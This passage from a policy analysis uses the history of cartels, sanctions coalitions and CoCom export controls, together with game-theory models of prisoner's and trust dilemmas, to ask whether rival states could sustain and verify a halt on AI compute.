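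Both price wars ended, and the one in 2020 began with an open disagreement about future quotas, not the discovery of secret cheating. Disputes over quotas can also drive members out. Angola left OPEC at the start of 2024 after objecting to its quota, and OPEC carried on, as it had after Qatar left in 2019. A cartel that loses a modest producer still controls most of its former output, but an agreement that needed every member could not have survived these departures so easily.

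### Where the grim trigger fits and where it fails

The bromine cartel is one of the clearest cases in favour of the theory. Dow Chemical, an American company, had agreed to leave certain regions to German producers, and the agreement depended on the Germans' threat to retaliate by selling in Dow's markets. When war prevented the Germans from exporting, they could no longer carry out that threat. Dow began selling in their markets as soon as it understood this.

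The evidence on patience also supports the theory, though less clearly. Among the 81 modern cartels, Levenstein and Suslow found that the yearly risk of a cartel ending for reasons other than outside investigation was more than three times as high when a member could not cover its interest payments. A firm close to bankruptcy cares little about profits in five years' time. Market interest rates had no detectable effect in that study. However, *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, their study of more than 500 American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, found that cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high.

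Among the 81 cartels, which had between 2 and 35 members, the number of members had no clear effect on natural deaths, despite the laboratory results on group size. Many of the larger cartels relied on a trade association, and cartels with such help were much less likely to die a natural death. Organisation may have offset the difficulty of having more members, although large groups that could not organise themselves might never have formed a cartel.

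The theory fits the evidence least well on punishment. Almost every cartel in the modern sample could threaten retaliation, but only 19 per cent are known to have carried it out. That rarity is consistent with the grim trigger, but the cartels that did retaliate were roughly two and a half to four times as likely to die a natural death in any given year as those that did not, depending on the statistical model. A third of the cartels had agreed in advance how a member that sold too much would compensate the others, and their risk of natural death was more than 80 per cent lower.

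These figures do not prove that retaliation destroys cartels, because a cartel already in trouble has more cheating to punish, and the data show only whether a cartel ever retaliated, not when. But they also do not support the idea that carrying out punishments restores discipline. Most of the cartels concentrated on making cheating easier to detect. About 80 per cent exchanged sales or price figures, and a similar share assigned customers or territories to particular members.

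Grim-trigger theory also leaves out what firms learn from earlier agreements. Swedish brewers spent a decade in largely unsuccessful negotiations before they formed a cartel with better controls in 1894. A second cartel, formed in 1906, lasted fifty years. Two statistical studies in the 2006 survey found that more experienced cartels tended to last longer. When an agreement failed, these firms lost some profit and learned how to write a better one.

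## What does the record of multinational embargoes show?

An embargo can fail even if every member complies, because the target may endure the loss of trade or buy from someone else. Both the members' compliance and its effect on the target therefore matter. Most of the evidence covers economic sanctions in general, meaning any measure, from aid cuts to full embargoes, that one or more states impose to make a target change its policy.

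Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, pointed out that no statistical test had confirmed governments' usual assumption that sanctions work better with more partners. He also noted that at least four studies had found that cooperation was lowest when sanctions succeeded. Yet coalitions with significant cooperation had more trade to withhold, accounting for 56 per cent of their target's trade on average, compared with 18 per cent for states acting alone.

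### Why large coalitions often failed

Drezner considers three explanations. The first is that a leading state looks for partners mainly in disputes so important that neither side will give way, as in the long conflict between the United States and Iran. The second is that the principle uniting the partners rules out a compromise. In late 1990 Iraq offered to leave all of Kuwait except two islands, but the coalition could not accept without giving up the principle of sovereignty its members had agreed on. The third, which is closest to cartel theory, is that partners promise to cooperate and then cheat or leave.

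Drezner tested these explanations on sanctions imposed between 1914 and 1990. If hard disputes caused the failures, countries should have cooperated more in territorial disputes and against hostile targets, and sanctions with more cooperation should have lasted longer. If rigid principles caused them, international organisations should have been more likely to support sanctions over violated sovereignty, and those sanctions should have lasted longer. He found no clear sign of any of these patterns.

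The results fitted the enforcement explanation better. More cooperation among the sanctioning states was associated with larger concessions from the target when an international organisation supported the sanctions, and with smaller concessions when none did. The table compares the sum of Drezner's estimates for each type of coalition with sanctions by a single state without such support. A positive score means larger concessions than in the single-state case, for a given economic cost to the target.

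| Cooperation with the leading state | Without an organisation's support | With an organisation's support |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | −0.59 | −0.16 |
| Modest | −1.19 | +0.16 |
| Significant | −1.78 | +0.48 |

More cooperation also raised the cost to the target, but that added only about 0.15 on the same scale for each step up in cooperation. Drezner concludes that a coalition without an organisation behind it does worse than a single state, and that one with an organisation does better. The scores support the first conclusion more strongly than the second. A coalition with an organisation's support does much better than one without it, but only slightly better than a state acting alone, and no better if cooperation is minor. The estimates are also imprecise, because organisations supported only 24 of the sanctions episodes, and only ten had significant cooperation.

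Drezner then rules out private smuggling as the explanation for the difference in outcomes between coalitions with and without an organisation's support. If smugglers had cancelled out the members' efforts, larger coalitions without that support would have done the target no more economic harm than smaller ones. But significant cooperation cost targets 3.3 per cent of national income without an organisation and 3.7 per cent with one, compared with about 1 per cent when a state acted alone. Drezner infers that targets expected unsupported coalitions to fall apart and waited for this to happen. The inference is indirect, because he did not count how many members left.

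According to Drezner, organisations help mainly by reassuring each member that the others are still complying, not by punishing those that stop. They can also pass money to wavering members, as happened with Jordan and Turkey during the sanctions on Iraq, and help governments resist pressure from domestic exporters. Cartels show a similar pattern, since those with trade associations tended to last longer and retaliation was rare. However, organisations may prefer to support coalitions that are already firm, which would make their help look more effective than it is.

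### The grain embargo of 1980

In January 1980, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Carter restricted American grain sales to it. Eight days later the other main exporters, Canada, the European Community, Australia and Argentina, promised not to take advantage of the restrictions. The Soviet Union then offered Argentina 25 per cent more than the market price. Argentina announced that it would not take part in the embargo, and in April it signed a five-year agreement to supply the Soviet Union.

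An offer of a higher price can greatly increase a supplier's gain from cheating on an embargo. If a tonne of grain sells for $100 and costs $90 to supply, the profit is $10. At $125 the profit is $35, so a 25 per cent higher price makes each sale three and a half times as profitable.

Australia and then Canada also began selling more grain to the Soviet Union, which imported a record 31 million tonnes that year. President Reagan ended the embargo three months after taking office. Drezner calls this backsliding, in which one member's departure leads the others to expect more departures and to see less value in their own restraint.

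Argentina acted openly, so the other exporters could detect what it was doing almost immediately. Better inspection would not have saved the embargo, because they could retaliate in kind only by supplying the target themselves.

### A larger set of cases with a different result

Miers and Morgan (2002), in *Multilateral Sanctions and Foreign Policy Success*, used a model of states' policy preferences to explain why coalitions might fail more often than single states. According to Walentek's summary in *Instrumental or Symbolic?*, the model predicts that a coalition making a single demand should do better than a state acting alone, but that a coalition making several demands should do so only if it works through an international organisation.

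Making several demands could divide a coalition. Suppose three states want a target to free its political prisoners and close a missile factory. If the target frees the prisoners but keeps the factory, the member that cared most about the prisoners may lift its sanctions. The other two must then continue with a weaker coalition or accept less than they asked for. A single demand gives the target fewer ways to satisfy one member without satisfying the rest.

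Bapat and Morgan (2009), in *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, re-examined the question using a new set of 888 cases, several times as many as Drezner had. This time multilateral sanctions worked more often than unilateral ones, particularly in security disputes. The results also fitted the predictions about the number of demands, but Walentek warns that few of the multilateral cases involved several issues, so errors in classifying them could have affected this finding.

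The new cases came from the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes an expanded version with 1,412 cases, including threats that states never carried out. A target may give in to a threat alone, so leaving those cases out would make sanctions look less effective than they are.

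The larger dataset is not always a better guide to long embargoes. Of its 1,412 cases, 567 involved no imposed sanctions, and 672 were purely trade disputes. Persuading a country to drop a tariff does not show that a coalition could deny a rival an important technology for ten years. Cases with a known end date lasted only 2.4 years on average.

All these studies also need a definition of success. Hufbauer, whose data Drezner used, wrote in an essay for Cato Unbound that governments often impose sanctions because the public wants them to do something, and that in many such cases informed officials hardly expect the target to change course. His scale does not count satisfying the public as a success. If coalitions impose sanctions for this reason more often than single states do, they will seem less effective even when their members comply fully.

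The two datasets therefore give different results on whether partners help in general. Their results are more similar for international organisations, whose involvement was associated with better results in Drezner's cases and, when the members had several demands, in Bapat and Morgan's.

### Repeated dealings or a good reputation?

Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), as Walentek describes it, distinguishes three ways two states can come to impose sanctions together. In the first, both want to impose them anyway, so neither is tempted to cheat. In the second, they face a prisoner's dilemma. In the third, a powerful state forces a reluctant one to join. Martin's study of 99 sanctions cases found that international organisations were crucial in coordinating them. It also found that costly sanctions attracted more cooperation, possibly because a state willing to bear a large cost is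 more likely to persuade others that it will persist.

Walentek models the second situation as a repeated game. A joint embargo brings each state a benefit b at a cost c, so C = b − c, T = b and N = 0. If w is the chance that the two states will deal with each other again, cooperation can last if

w ≥ c/b.

This is the grim-trigger condition with w, the chance of meeting the same partner again, in place of δ. Reputation can also support cooperation, which then requires q ≥ c/b, where q is the chance that other states know how a state behaved towards earlier partners. With b = 5 and c = 2, either w or q has to be at least 0.4. A state that sees only a 0.3 chance of meeting its partner again could still have reason to comply if half of its future partners would hear about a breach.

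A later version of the study adds a simple market to show why a state is tempted to keep selling when the other stops. Suppose each of two states earns $100 million a year from the target when both sell to it. If one stops selling, the other can raise its price and earn $225 million. If both stop, they earn nothing from the target, so a joint embargo must bring each a political benefit worth more than $100 million a year to be worthwhile. If that benefit is worth $150 million to each state, and disappears when either one sells, the lowest δ that sustains the embargo is (225 − 150)/(225 − 100), or 0.6. If it is worth $200 million, the lowest δ is 0.2.

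Walentek tested both mechanisms on TIES data. The later version covers 1,325 cases with a clear leading state, 285 of them multilateral. It measures the leader's reputation by how committed the leader had seemed in up to five of its previous sanctions episodes. The main measure of repeated dealings is the number of years the leader had belonged to the organisation coordinating the sanctions. Two others are the number of international organisations the leader belonged to and its combined years of membership in them.

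The early version reported that both reputation and years in the coordinating organisation predicted multilateral sanctions. In the later version, reputation remained a strong predictor, but years in the organisation had no significant effect on their own and helped only leaders with a weak record of commitment. An average length of membership raised such a leader's chance of forming a coalition to about that of states with better reputations.

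This partly supports the idea that long relationships can make up for mistrust, but the study tests only part of the theory. A leader's years in an organisation do not show how often it dealt with a particular partner. The study also measures whether a coalition formed, not whether its members later complied. Argentina's promise in 1980 shows that an agreement to cooperate can be a poor guide to compliance.

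### What partners add and what they pay

In *Brothers in Arms* (2023), Chowdhry, Hinz and colleagues used a model of world trade to simulate two coalitions, one that imposed sanctions on Iran in 2012 over its nuclear programme and one that did so on Russia in 2014 after it annexed Crimea. They estimated how much the sanctions had raised the cost of trade in each industry, then calculated what would have happened with different members or stricter rules.

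The table gives the target's estimated loss of economic welfare, broadly its loss of real income.

| Target and measures | Actual coalition | Every country takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, actual sanctions | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| Iran, complete embargo | 4.0% | 13.2% |
| Russia, actual sanctions | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Russia, complete embargo | 8.8% | 15.2% |

Bringing every outsider into the sanctions on Iran would have added slightly more pressure than closing every gap in the existing members' sanctions. For Russia, closing the gaps mattered far more than adding members. The coalition could have multiplied Russia's loss by six without any new members, but it had chosen to leave most oil and gas trade alone. An embargo may therefore be weak because its members agreed to exempt some trade, rather than because of cheating or outside supply.

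Partners make one another's sanctions more effective because the target has fewer places left to trade. The average coalition member added 20 per cent more to Iran's loss, and 12 per cent more to Russia's, by joining last than by acting alone. China would have been by far the most valuable additional member, raising Iran's loss by nearly 75 per cent and Russia's by about 22 per cent.

Joint action cut the members' average loss by 4.5 per cent in the Russian case, because Russia had to lower its prices when it lost several markets at once. In the Iranian case it raised their average loss by about 15 per cent, because the members stopped buying Iranian oil, competed for other supplies and drove up the price. Norway, an oil exporter, gained from the joint embargo. A new member can therefore make it easier or harder for the others to stay, depending on the goods involved.

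The burden was also very uneven. Greece, South Korea and Turkey lost the most from the sanctions on Iran, and Lithuania, Estonia and Ukraine lost the most from those on Russia. Chowdhry and colleagues calculated that equalising the members' losses would take transfers of $2.9 billion for Iran and $4.9 billion for Russia, with the United States paying the most. The Iranian figure is uncertain, since *Economists reveal the costs of sanctions*, a 2024 summary of the published study, gives $591 million. Hinz suggested in a statement carried by the news service idw that such payments could make coalitions more durable. This is plausible, but the simulations cannot test it because they assume that every member complies.

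### Forty-four years of CoCom

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, restricted Western sales of arms, nuclear equipment and advanced civilian technology, including computers, to the Soviet bloc. It began work in 1950 and ended on 31 March 1994. By then its 17 members were most of NATO, plus Japan and Australia, according to Wikipedia's *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls*.

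CoCom had a small office in Paris but no treaty and no power to punish anyone. The members agreed on lists of restricted goods, and each enforced them under its own laws. They decided by consensus, so any one member could block a new restriction or another member's sale.

The restrictions cost some members more than others. Western European countries traded much more with the Soviet bloc than the United States did, so they had a lower C and usually a higher T. They pressed for shorter lists, and in 1954 the members removed many items. In 1957 Britain stopped applying the stricter rules on sales to China, and most other members followed. The United States kept its own embargo on China, but CoCom continued despite the disagreement.

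Exceptions let members sell some listed goods without leaving the embargo. A government could ask the others to approve a particular sale, sometimes with conditions on how the buyer would use the product. In 1971 the United States dropped its objection to the sale of two large British computers to a Soviet physics institute, on terms meant to reveal any military use. The United States was one of the heaviest users of exceptions in the 1970s. After the invasion of Afghanistan, it refused to approve exceptions for sales to the Soviet Union for most of the next decade.

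American leverage held the arrangement together, but it had limits. A 1951 law threatened to end aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, although presidents could waive the penalty and did. Later, foreign companies that used American parts or technology needed American permission to re-export them. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to use this power to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to honour their contracts, and the United States withdrew the measures within months.

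CoCom lasted far longer than the average of about five years for sanctions in Drezner's data. Its members shared a fear of the target and made many of the goods it could not easily buy elsewhere. They also relaxed their demands on one another when the strain grew. CoCom ended after the Soviet Union broke up and the main reason for restraint was gone. It is a single case and proves little about the average embargo, but its history fits the view that flexible limits can outlast strict ones.

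### The machines that made quieter propellers

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules involved Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, and Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case* dates the first purchase to April 1981, when a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB obtained four machines for $17.4 million. Each could shape propellers 30 feet across. Smoother propellers make a submarine quieter and therefore harder to find. Japan's trade ministry was told that the machines were a simpler model that the rules allowed, and that they were for a civilian electricity project.

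| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1981 | Soviet buyers obtain the first four machines on paper |
| 1982–84 | Eight machines reach the Soviet Union |
| December 1985 | A former employee of a Japanese trading company writes to CoCom |
| 1986 | Toshiba Machine denies the claim, and Japan reports no violation |
| Spring 1987 | The case becomes public and Japanese police investigate |
| August 1988 | A new American law penalises the companies |

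The first delivery came about three years before the letter and more than four years before the Japanese police acted. Officials learned of the deliveries from an insider, not from an inspection. A report from the US National Academies explains that Japan's system relied largely on trusting companies to describe their exports truthfully. This had seemed to work without major controversy for over thirty years.

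The eight machines that caused the scandal were a small part of the trade in such equipment. A Norwegian inquiry found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Much of the equipment went to military sites.

Such delays make a penalty much less effective. Suppose a company values a dollar next year at 90 cents today and expects a one-in-five chance of being caught. If the penalty comes seven years after the deal, as the American one did, it has to be more than ten times the profit from the sale to deter the company. If it comes after one year, six times the profit would be enough.

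The other members aimed their response at the offenders and kept the embargo in place. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, two employees of Toshiba Machine received suspended prison sentences, and the American law banned imports for three years from the companies directly responsible. Japan and Norway tightened their controls. A US government paper in the CIA's archive had argued against making trade sanctions mandatory, on the grounds that they could harm American business, security and foreign relations, and that better controls in the allied countries would be more effective.

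Nobody could take back the machines or what Soviet engineers had learned from them. The United States said the machines had greatly helped Soviet submarines avoid detection, but the extent is disputed because the submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. Either way, the lasting benefit went to the target of the embargo and the sellers got only money, whereas a state that cheated on a compute halt would keep the lasting benefit itself.

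### Members that cheat and outsiders that sell

The evidence suggests that members are more responsible than outsiders for the collapse of coalitions, although outsiders do more to limit the harm coalitions cause. Drezner's estimates link unsupported coalitions to much smaller concessions, while outside help for the target had no clear effect on the outcome. The grain embargo also unravelled after a country that had promised restraint broke its promise. Most of the known leaks in CoCom came from companies in member states, because few other countries could make the goods.

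Countries outside an embargo matter more when many countries can supply or buy the product. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, China and India kept buying Russian oil. Wei cites an estimate that the Russian economy shrank by 2.1 per cent that year, much less than many had expected. Chowdhry and colleagues cite a study of 96 episodes of American sanctions, in which other countries tended to cooperate when they had little to lose by it and to trade with the target when they had a lot to lose.

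The record probably understates the harm that outsiders do to embargoes. Wei finds that a state is less likely to impose sanctions if another country would help the target for political reasons. Embargoes that outsiders would have ruined may therefore never begin, so they don't appear among the recorded failures. Members' broken promises are easier to count because they can occur only after members have agreed to an embargo.

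A member can also become an outside supplier. Argentina left the embargo after a few days and kept selling for the rest of it. Because it left openly, there was no dispute about evidence of a breach. The remaining members had the same options as if Argentina had never joined. They could pay it to stop, threaten some other part of its trade, or accept its sales.

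## Would rival powers want to keep a halt on AI compute?

Argentina abandoned the grain embargo of 1980 because Soviet orders were worth more to it than restraint. Cheating on a compute halt would be riskier. The cheating state might build an AI system that gave it lasting power over its rivals, but it might also build one that escaped its control and destroyed them all. A government that feared losing control enough would prefer mutual restraint (C) to cheating on a loyal partner (T). It would not want to cheat on a partner it trusted, so a halt would depend more on assurance that others were complying than on threats of punishment.

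### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Critics of a moratorium usually describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. They assume that the first state to build superintelligence gains supremacy and that a state which stops alone falls behind. They also assume, often without saying so, that these stakes outweigh the risk of losing control of the AI. On these assumptions, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites an American Enterprise Institute commentary warning that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The commentary pointed out that the head of China's Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence, with over $53 billion of investment.

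Gan shows what the payoffs in such a dilemma could consist of. Each country values survival at 1 and full control over AI at 4, and expects half of that control if both race or both pause. A catastrophe destroys all of this. Its chance is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both do. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. So

C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

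N = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0

S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

The order of the payoffs depends on these illustrative values. If a country racing alone faced a chance of catastrophe above 34 per cent, rather than the 20 per cent assumed here, T would fall below 2.5 and neither country would want to break the pause.

Gan's simulations also suggest that restraint by one side can increase the danger to everyone. Limiting the leader's monthly risk lowers the chance that its own project causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent. But if the follower keeps racing, the same limit raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent, because the follower can catch up late in the race, when the systems are most dangerous. A government that accepted these figures would have good reason not to stop alone, but the figures don't count against a joint halt.

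### The case for a trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that people who want the United States to race to superintelligence should, on their own assumptions, be afraid of the race. Those people assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed, rational and concerned above all with their own survival. Katzke and Futerman start from these assumptions without defending them.

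One danger is war, because a system that could neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent would threaten that rival's existence, and the rival might attack the data centres before the project was finished. Secrecy would do little to prevent this, since the rival can keep up if its spies steal the work and has more reason to attack if they can't.

The race also makes the system harder to control. One state could gain a decisive lead only if capabilities rose too fast for others to respond, and that would leave little time to develop methods of control. Even a system that obeyed its owners would give enormous power to the few people in charge of it, which could end democracy in the country that won. If each of the three dangers had an independent one-in-five chance of ruining the winner, the winner would escape all three only about half the time.

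Katzke and Futerman conclude that the AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to racing alone but would race if it expected the other to. Their illustrative payoffs amount to 10 for mutual restraint (C), 2 for racing alone (T), 1 for mutual racing (N) and 0 for holding back alone (S). The grim-trigger threshold, (T − C)/(T − N), is then negative, so even a completely impatient state would comply if it trusted its rival to do the same. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, because a state that expects its rival to race gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

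A state in a trust dilemma does better to comply if it thinks the chance that its rival will comply is at least

(N − S)/((N − S) + (C − T)).

With these payoffs, the confidence required is 1/9, or 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. However, their view of states implies that being at a rival's mercy is among the worst outcomes, and S = 0 hardly reflects that. With S = −100, the state would need to be 93 per cent confident. The figure falls to 38 per cent if a mutual race is nearly as bad, with N = −95. So even states that sincerely prefer restraint may need very good inspection, depending on how much worse stopping alone is than a mutual race.

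Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government concerned only with survival would still race. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it races, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, racing is the safer choice. A halt would reverse this only if it convinced the United States that the chance of China building a superintelligence despite the halt was below 10 per cent.

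### How perceived risk changes the game

Roussel and colleagues connect the two views with a model in which the type of game depends on what governments believe. Two states each decide once whether to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. Racing makes a state faster, but if it wins, its system has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe for both, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing brings no such risk, and one state still wins eventually, so the model's "moratorium" is closer to slow, safe development than to a permanent ban.

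With one of their settings and two equally capable states, a state that races while the other pauses wins 82 per cent of the time. Let X be the cost of a catastrophe, measured against the value of a safe win. The payoffs are then

C = 0.5

T = 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15X)

N = 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15X

S = 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.15X.

| Cost of catastrophe (X) | C | T | N | S | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
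| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 | Trust dilemma |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Each state pauses whatever the other does |

The game changes at X = 1.6 and again at X = 8.9. A government reaches the first point if it thinks a catastrophe would do somewhat more harm than victory would do good, even if it does not expect human extinction.

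A higher chance of catastrophe has the same effect as a higher cost if the speed gained by racing stays the same. At X = 5, racing against a rival that pauses is worthwhile only if the chance is 6.5 per cent or lower. Above 22 per cent, a state would pause even if its rival raced.

The points at which the game changes also depend on the value of winning. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of a safe win, they are X = 0.8 and X = 5.9. More uncertainty about the technology also favours restraint, because extra speed is then less likely to bring victory. Doubling the model's measure of uncertainty moves the two points to X = 0.8 and X = 2.2.

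States with unequal capabilities may want different things. Suppose the leader would win 90 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, and X = 2. The leader pauses even if the follower races, because it will probably win anyway and prefers to win safely. The follower races because that raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". In this example, both states pause once X exceeds about 3.7.

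Even two equally matched powers may disagree about the danger. If A puts X at 5 and B puts it at 1, A is willing to honour a pause but B would race. If A knows this, it races too. A halt between them therefore depends on whether the less worried government is willing to keep it.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon also combine the two views in a 2026 RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. According to Roussel and colleagues, the report's model includes states' beliefs about costs and timelines, and the returns they earn from AI during the race. Those returns could keep a state developing AI even if it doubted that it would be first.

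Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite a 2023 poll in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction, and government actions such as President Biden's executive order on AI safety and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. This is weak evidence about what governments want. Public opinion does not show how leaders rank the outcomes of a race, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI based on the paper, concedes that the major powers still seem to think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs.

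A reader of the essay objected that the race is mostly an American idea and that China is more interested in spreading cheap models through its industry. One reader's comment is weak evidence about Chinese policy. But in a trust dilemma, a mistaken American belief that China was racing could be enough to start a race neither side wanted.

### Racing and pacing when safety research advances

The states in that model choose only once, whereas the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at speed g. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities are at or below the threshold. Once the leading firm exceeds it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can happen at any moment. The hazard, or rate at which such a disaster occurs, can increase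 as that firm moves further above the threshold.

A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. If both race at speed 1, each firm's profit grows at a rate of α − β, and if both pace at speed g, it grows at g(α − β). Suppose the firms start level at the safety threshold, discount the future at a rate r, and face a constant hazard h whenever they are above the threshold. For each unit of current profit,

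value of pacing = 1/(r − g(α − β))

value of racing = 1/(r − (α − β) + h).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The left-hand side is the danger added by racing, and the right-hand side is the profit growth lost by pacing. If the hazard varies with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace h with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

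A higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, applies when a firm expects its rival to race regardless. If the firm is ahead and slows to speed g at the threshold, it loses (1 − g)α in profit growth but avoids the hazard until its rival catches up. Above this cutoff, the firm benefits from slowing down for a while, even though this shrinks its lead.

For example, let α be 40 per cent a year, β 20 per cent, r 25 per cent and g one half. The cutoffs are then 10 and 20 per cent a year.

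| Hazard per year | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 10.0 | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not |
| 15% | 6.7 | 5.0 | Both are equilibria |
| 25% | 6.7 | 3.3 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing regardless is not |

These results cover strategies that depend only on the current state of the race. At a hazard of 15 per cent, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. A firm that slowed down while its rival kept racing would give up progress for only a short period of safety.

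Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 4 and 8 per cent, because firms that pace give up less growth. Patience also helps if the hazard increases during a race, because a patient firm gives more weight to the dangerous later years. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold and is low enough, racing remains an equilibrium however close g comes to 1.

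Pacing can also fail if safety research is already too far behind. If the firms start above the threshold and pause, their existing models stay dangerous until safety research catches up. In the example, with a hazard of 15 per cent, two evenly matched firms would rather race than wait more than about 15 months. A compute halt that began with dangerous models already in use could fail for the same reason.

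If firms can also respond to past conduct, they can use a grim trigger, racing forever after any firm departs from pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, firms that start level at the threshold can pace permanently if and only if permanent pacing is worth at least as much to each of them as a mutual race.

If a race is worth more to a firm than pacing, no threat could keep it pacing. The firm can race whatever its rival does. The rival cannot go faster than it would in a mutual race, so the firm faces the same danger as in a mutual race and earns at least as much.

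Now suppose pacing is worth more than a mutual race. A firm that speeds up sets off that race without gaining a head start, because in this version of the model its rival sees the change and responds immediately. The firm therefore ends up worse off. The rival's threat to race is credible as long as the hazard is below (1 − g)α, because a firm's best response to a racing rival is then to race too.

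The most profitable agreement for the firms may not be the safest one. Fudenberg and Koh find that if a firm's profit grows fast enough with its own progress, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing.

Fudenberg and Koh only suggest that their results might extend from firms to the United States and China. The firms in their model lose only profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society. A government should care more than a company about the deaths of its citizens, which favours restraint, but it may also care more about dominating its rival, which makes restraint harder.

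### Would the other side resume the race?

A threat to resume the race is credible only if the state that has to carry it out prefers a mutual race (N) to waiting while the cheat advances (S). In Gan's model this requires

chance of surviving a mutual race × value of the control regained > extra cost of racing + extra risk of catastrophe × value of survival.

With the payoffs above, the left-hand side is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the right-hand side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, so the loyal country would restart.

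If only the danger of a mutual race increases, the threat stops being credible once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 53 per cent. At 80 per cent, N is −0.2 and S is still 0.6, so the loyal country would rather let the cheat win than join a race that would probably destroy them both. The order of payoffs is then T > C > S > N. Game theorists call this game chicken, and a player that can commit first to racing forces the other to give way.

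The danger that justifies a halt can therefore make it harder to enforce. In Gan's simulation, a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, so the threat to restart the race is not credible for the first 6.1 months. By then, safety research done during the pause has made a race survivable enough for the threat to be credible. The pause can last until month 10.4, when the growth of compute makes sufficient monitoring too expensive. For the first six months, something other than the fear of a renewed race would have to keep the parties in the agreement.

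Lower risk does not solve the problem. In a milder scenario, a mutual race has a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe and the threat is credible from the start. But the countries gain less from a pause, so they are willing to pay less for monitoring. The pause can therefore last only 0.1 months, or 5.3 months if monitoring costs half as much.

Fudenberg and Koh's model is more encouraging about high risks, since firms can pace without any threat once the effective hazard exceeds the upper cutoff. In that model, a single firm racing ahead creates the same hazard as two racing side by side, so a danger great enough to stop a rival from retaliating also discourages the firm from cheating. Under Gan's payoffs, however, a lone racer faces half the risk that two racers do. Gan's paradox is therefore most serious if racing against a rival is much more dangerous than racing alone, for instance because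 competition leads both sides to neglect safety.

Fudenberg and Koh also mention proposals by Hendrycks and colleagues and by the AI Futures Project to deter cheating by threatening instead to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres.

### Is a pause impossible?

According to one sceptical argument, no rational state could choose a pause, however dangerous it believed superintelligence to be. Its first premise is that the game is not repeated in the sense the folk theorems require. The first state to pass a certain level of capability could improve faster than its rivals and take permanent control. If the yearly chance of this does not shrink, the game is certain to end one day, which on this argument rules out the theorems.

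A constant chance that the game will end each year only lowers δ, so that inference is mistaken. The harder problem is that a state can end the game by winning it. At δ = 0.9, mutual compliance at C = 3 a year is worth 30, and a permanent breakdown at N = 1 a year is worth 10. If permanent victory is worth 200 and a failed breakout leaves the state with 10, a breakout is worth attempting when its chance of success is above 10.5 per cent.

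The winner's own risk changes this calculation. If the winner had a 50 per cent chance of losing control of its system, with a payoff of −100, victory would be worth only 50 on average. The chance of success would then have to exceed 50 per cent. A pause is therefore still possible when victory would end the game, but a good chance of secret success becomes much more dangerous to the agreement.

The argument's next premise is that nobody can verify compliance. A nuclear programme leaves physical traces, whereas research that aims at superintelligence may look like safety research until it succeeds. This is a serious objection to a ban on particular ideas or programs, but less serious for a limit on compute, because governments can see chip factories and very large data centres being built. If better methods allowed a small data centre to produce superintelligence, the objection would be serious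 for compute limits too.

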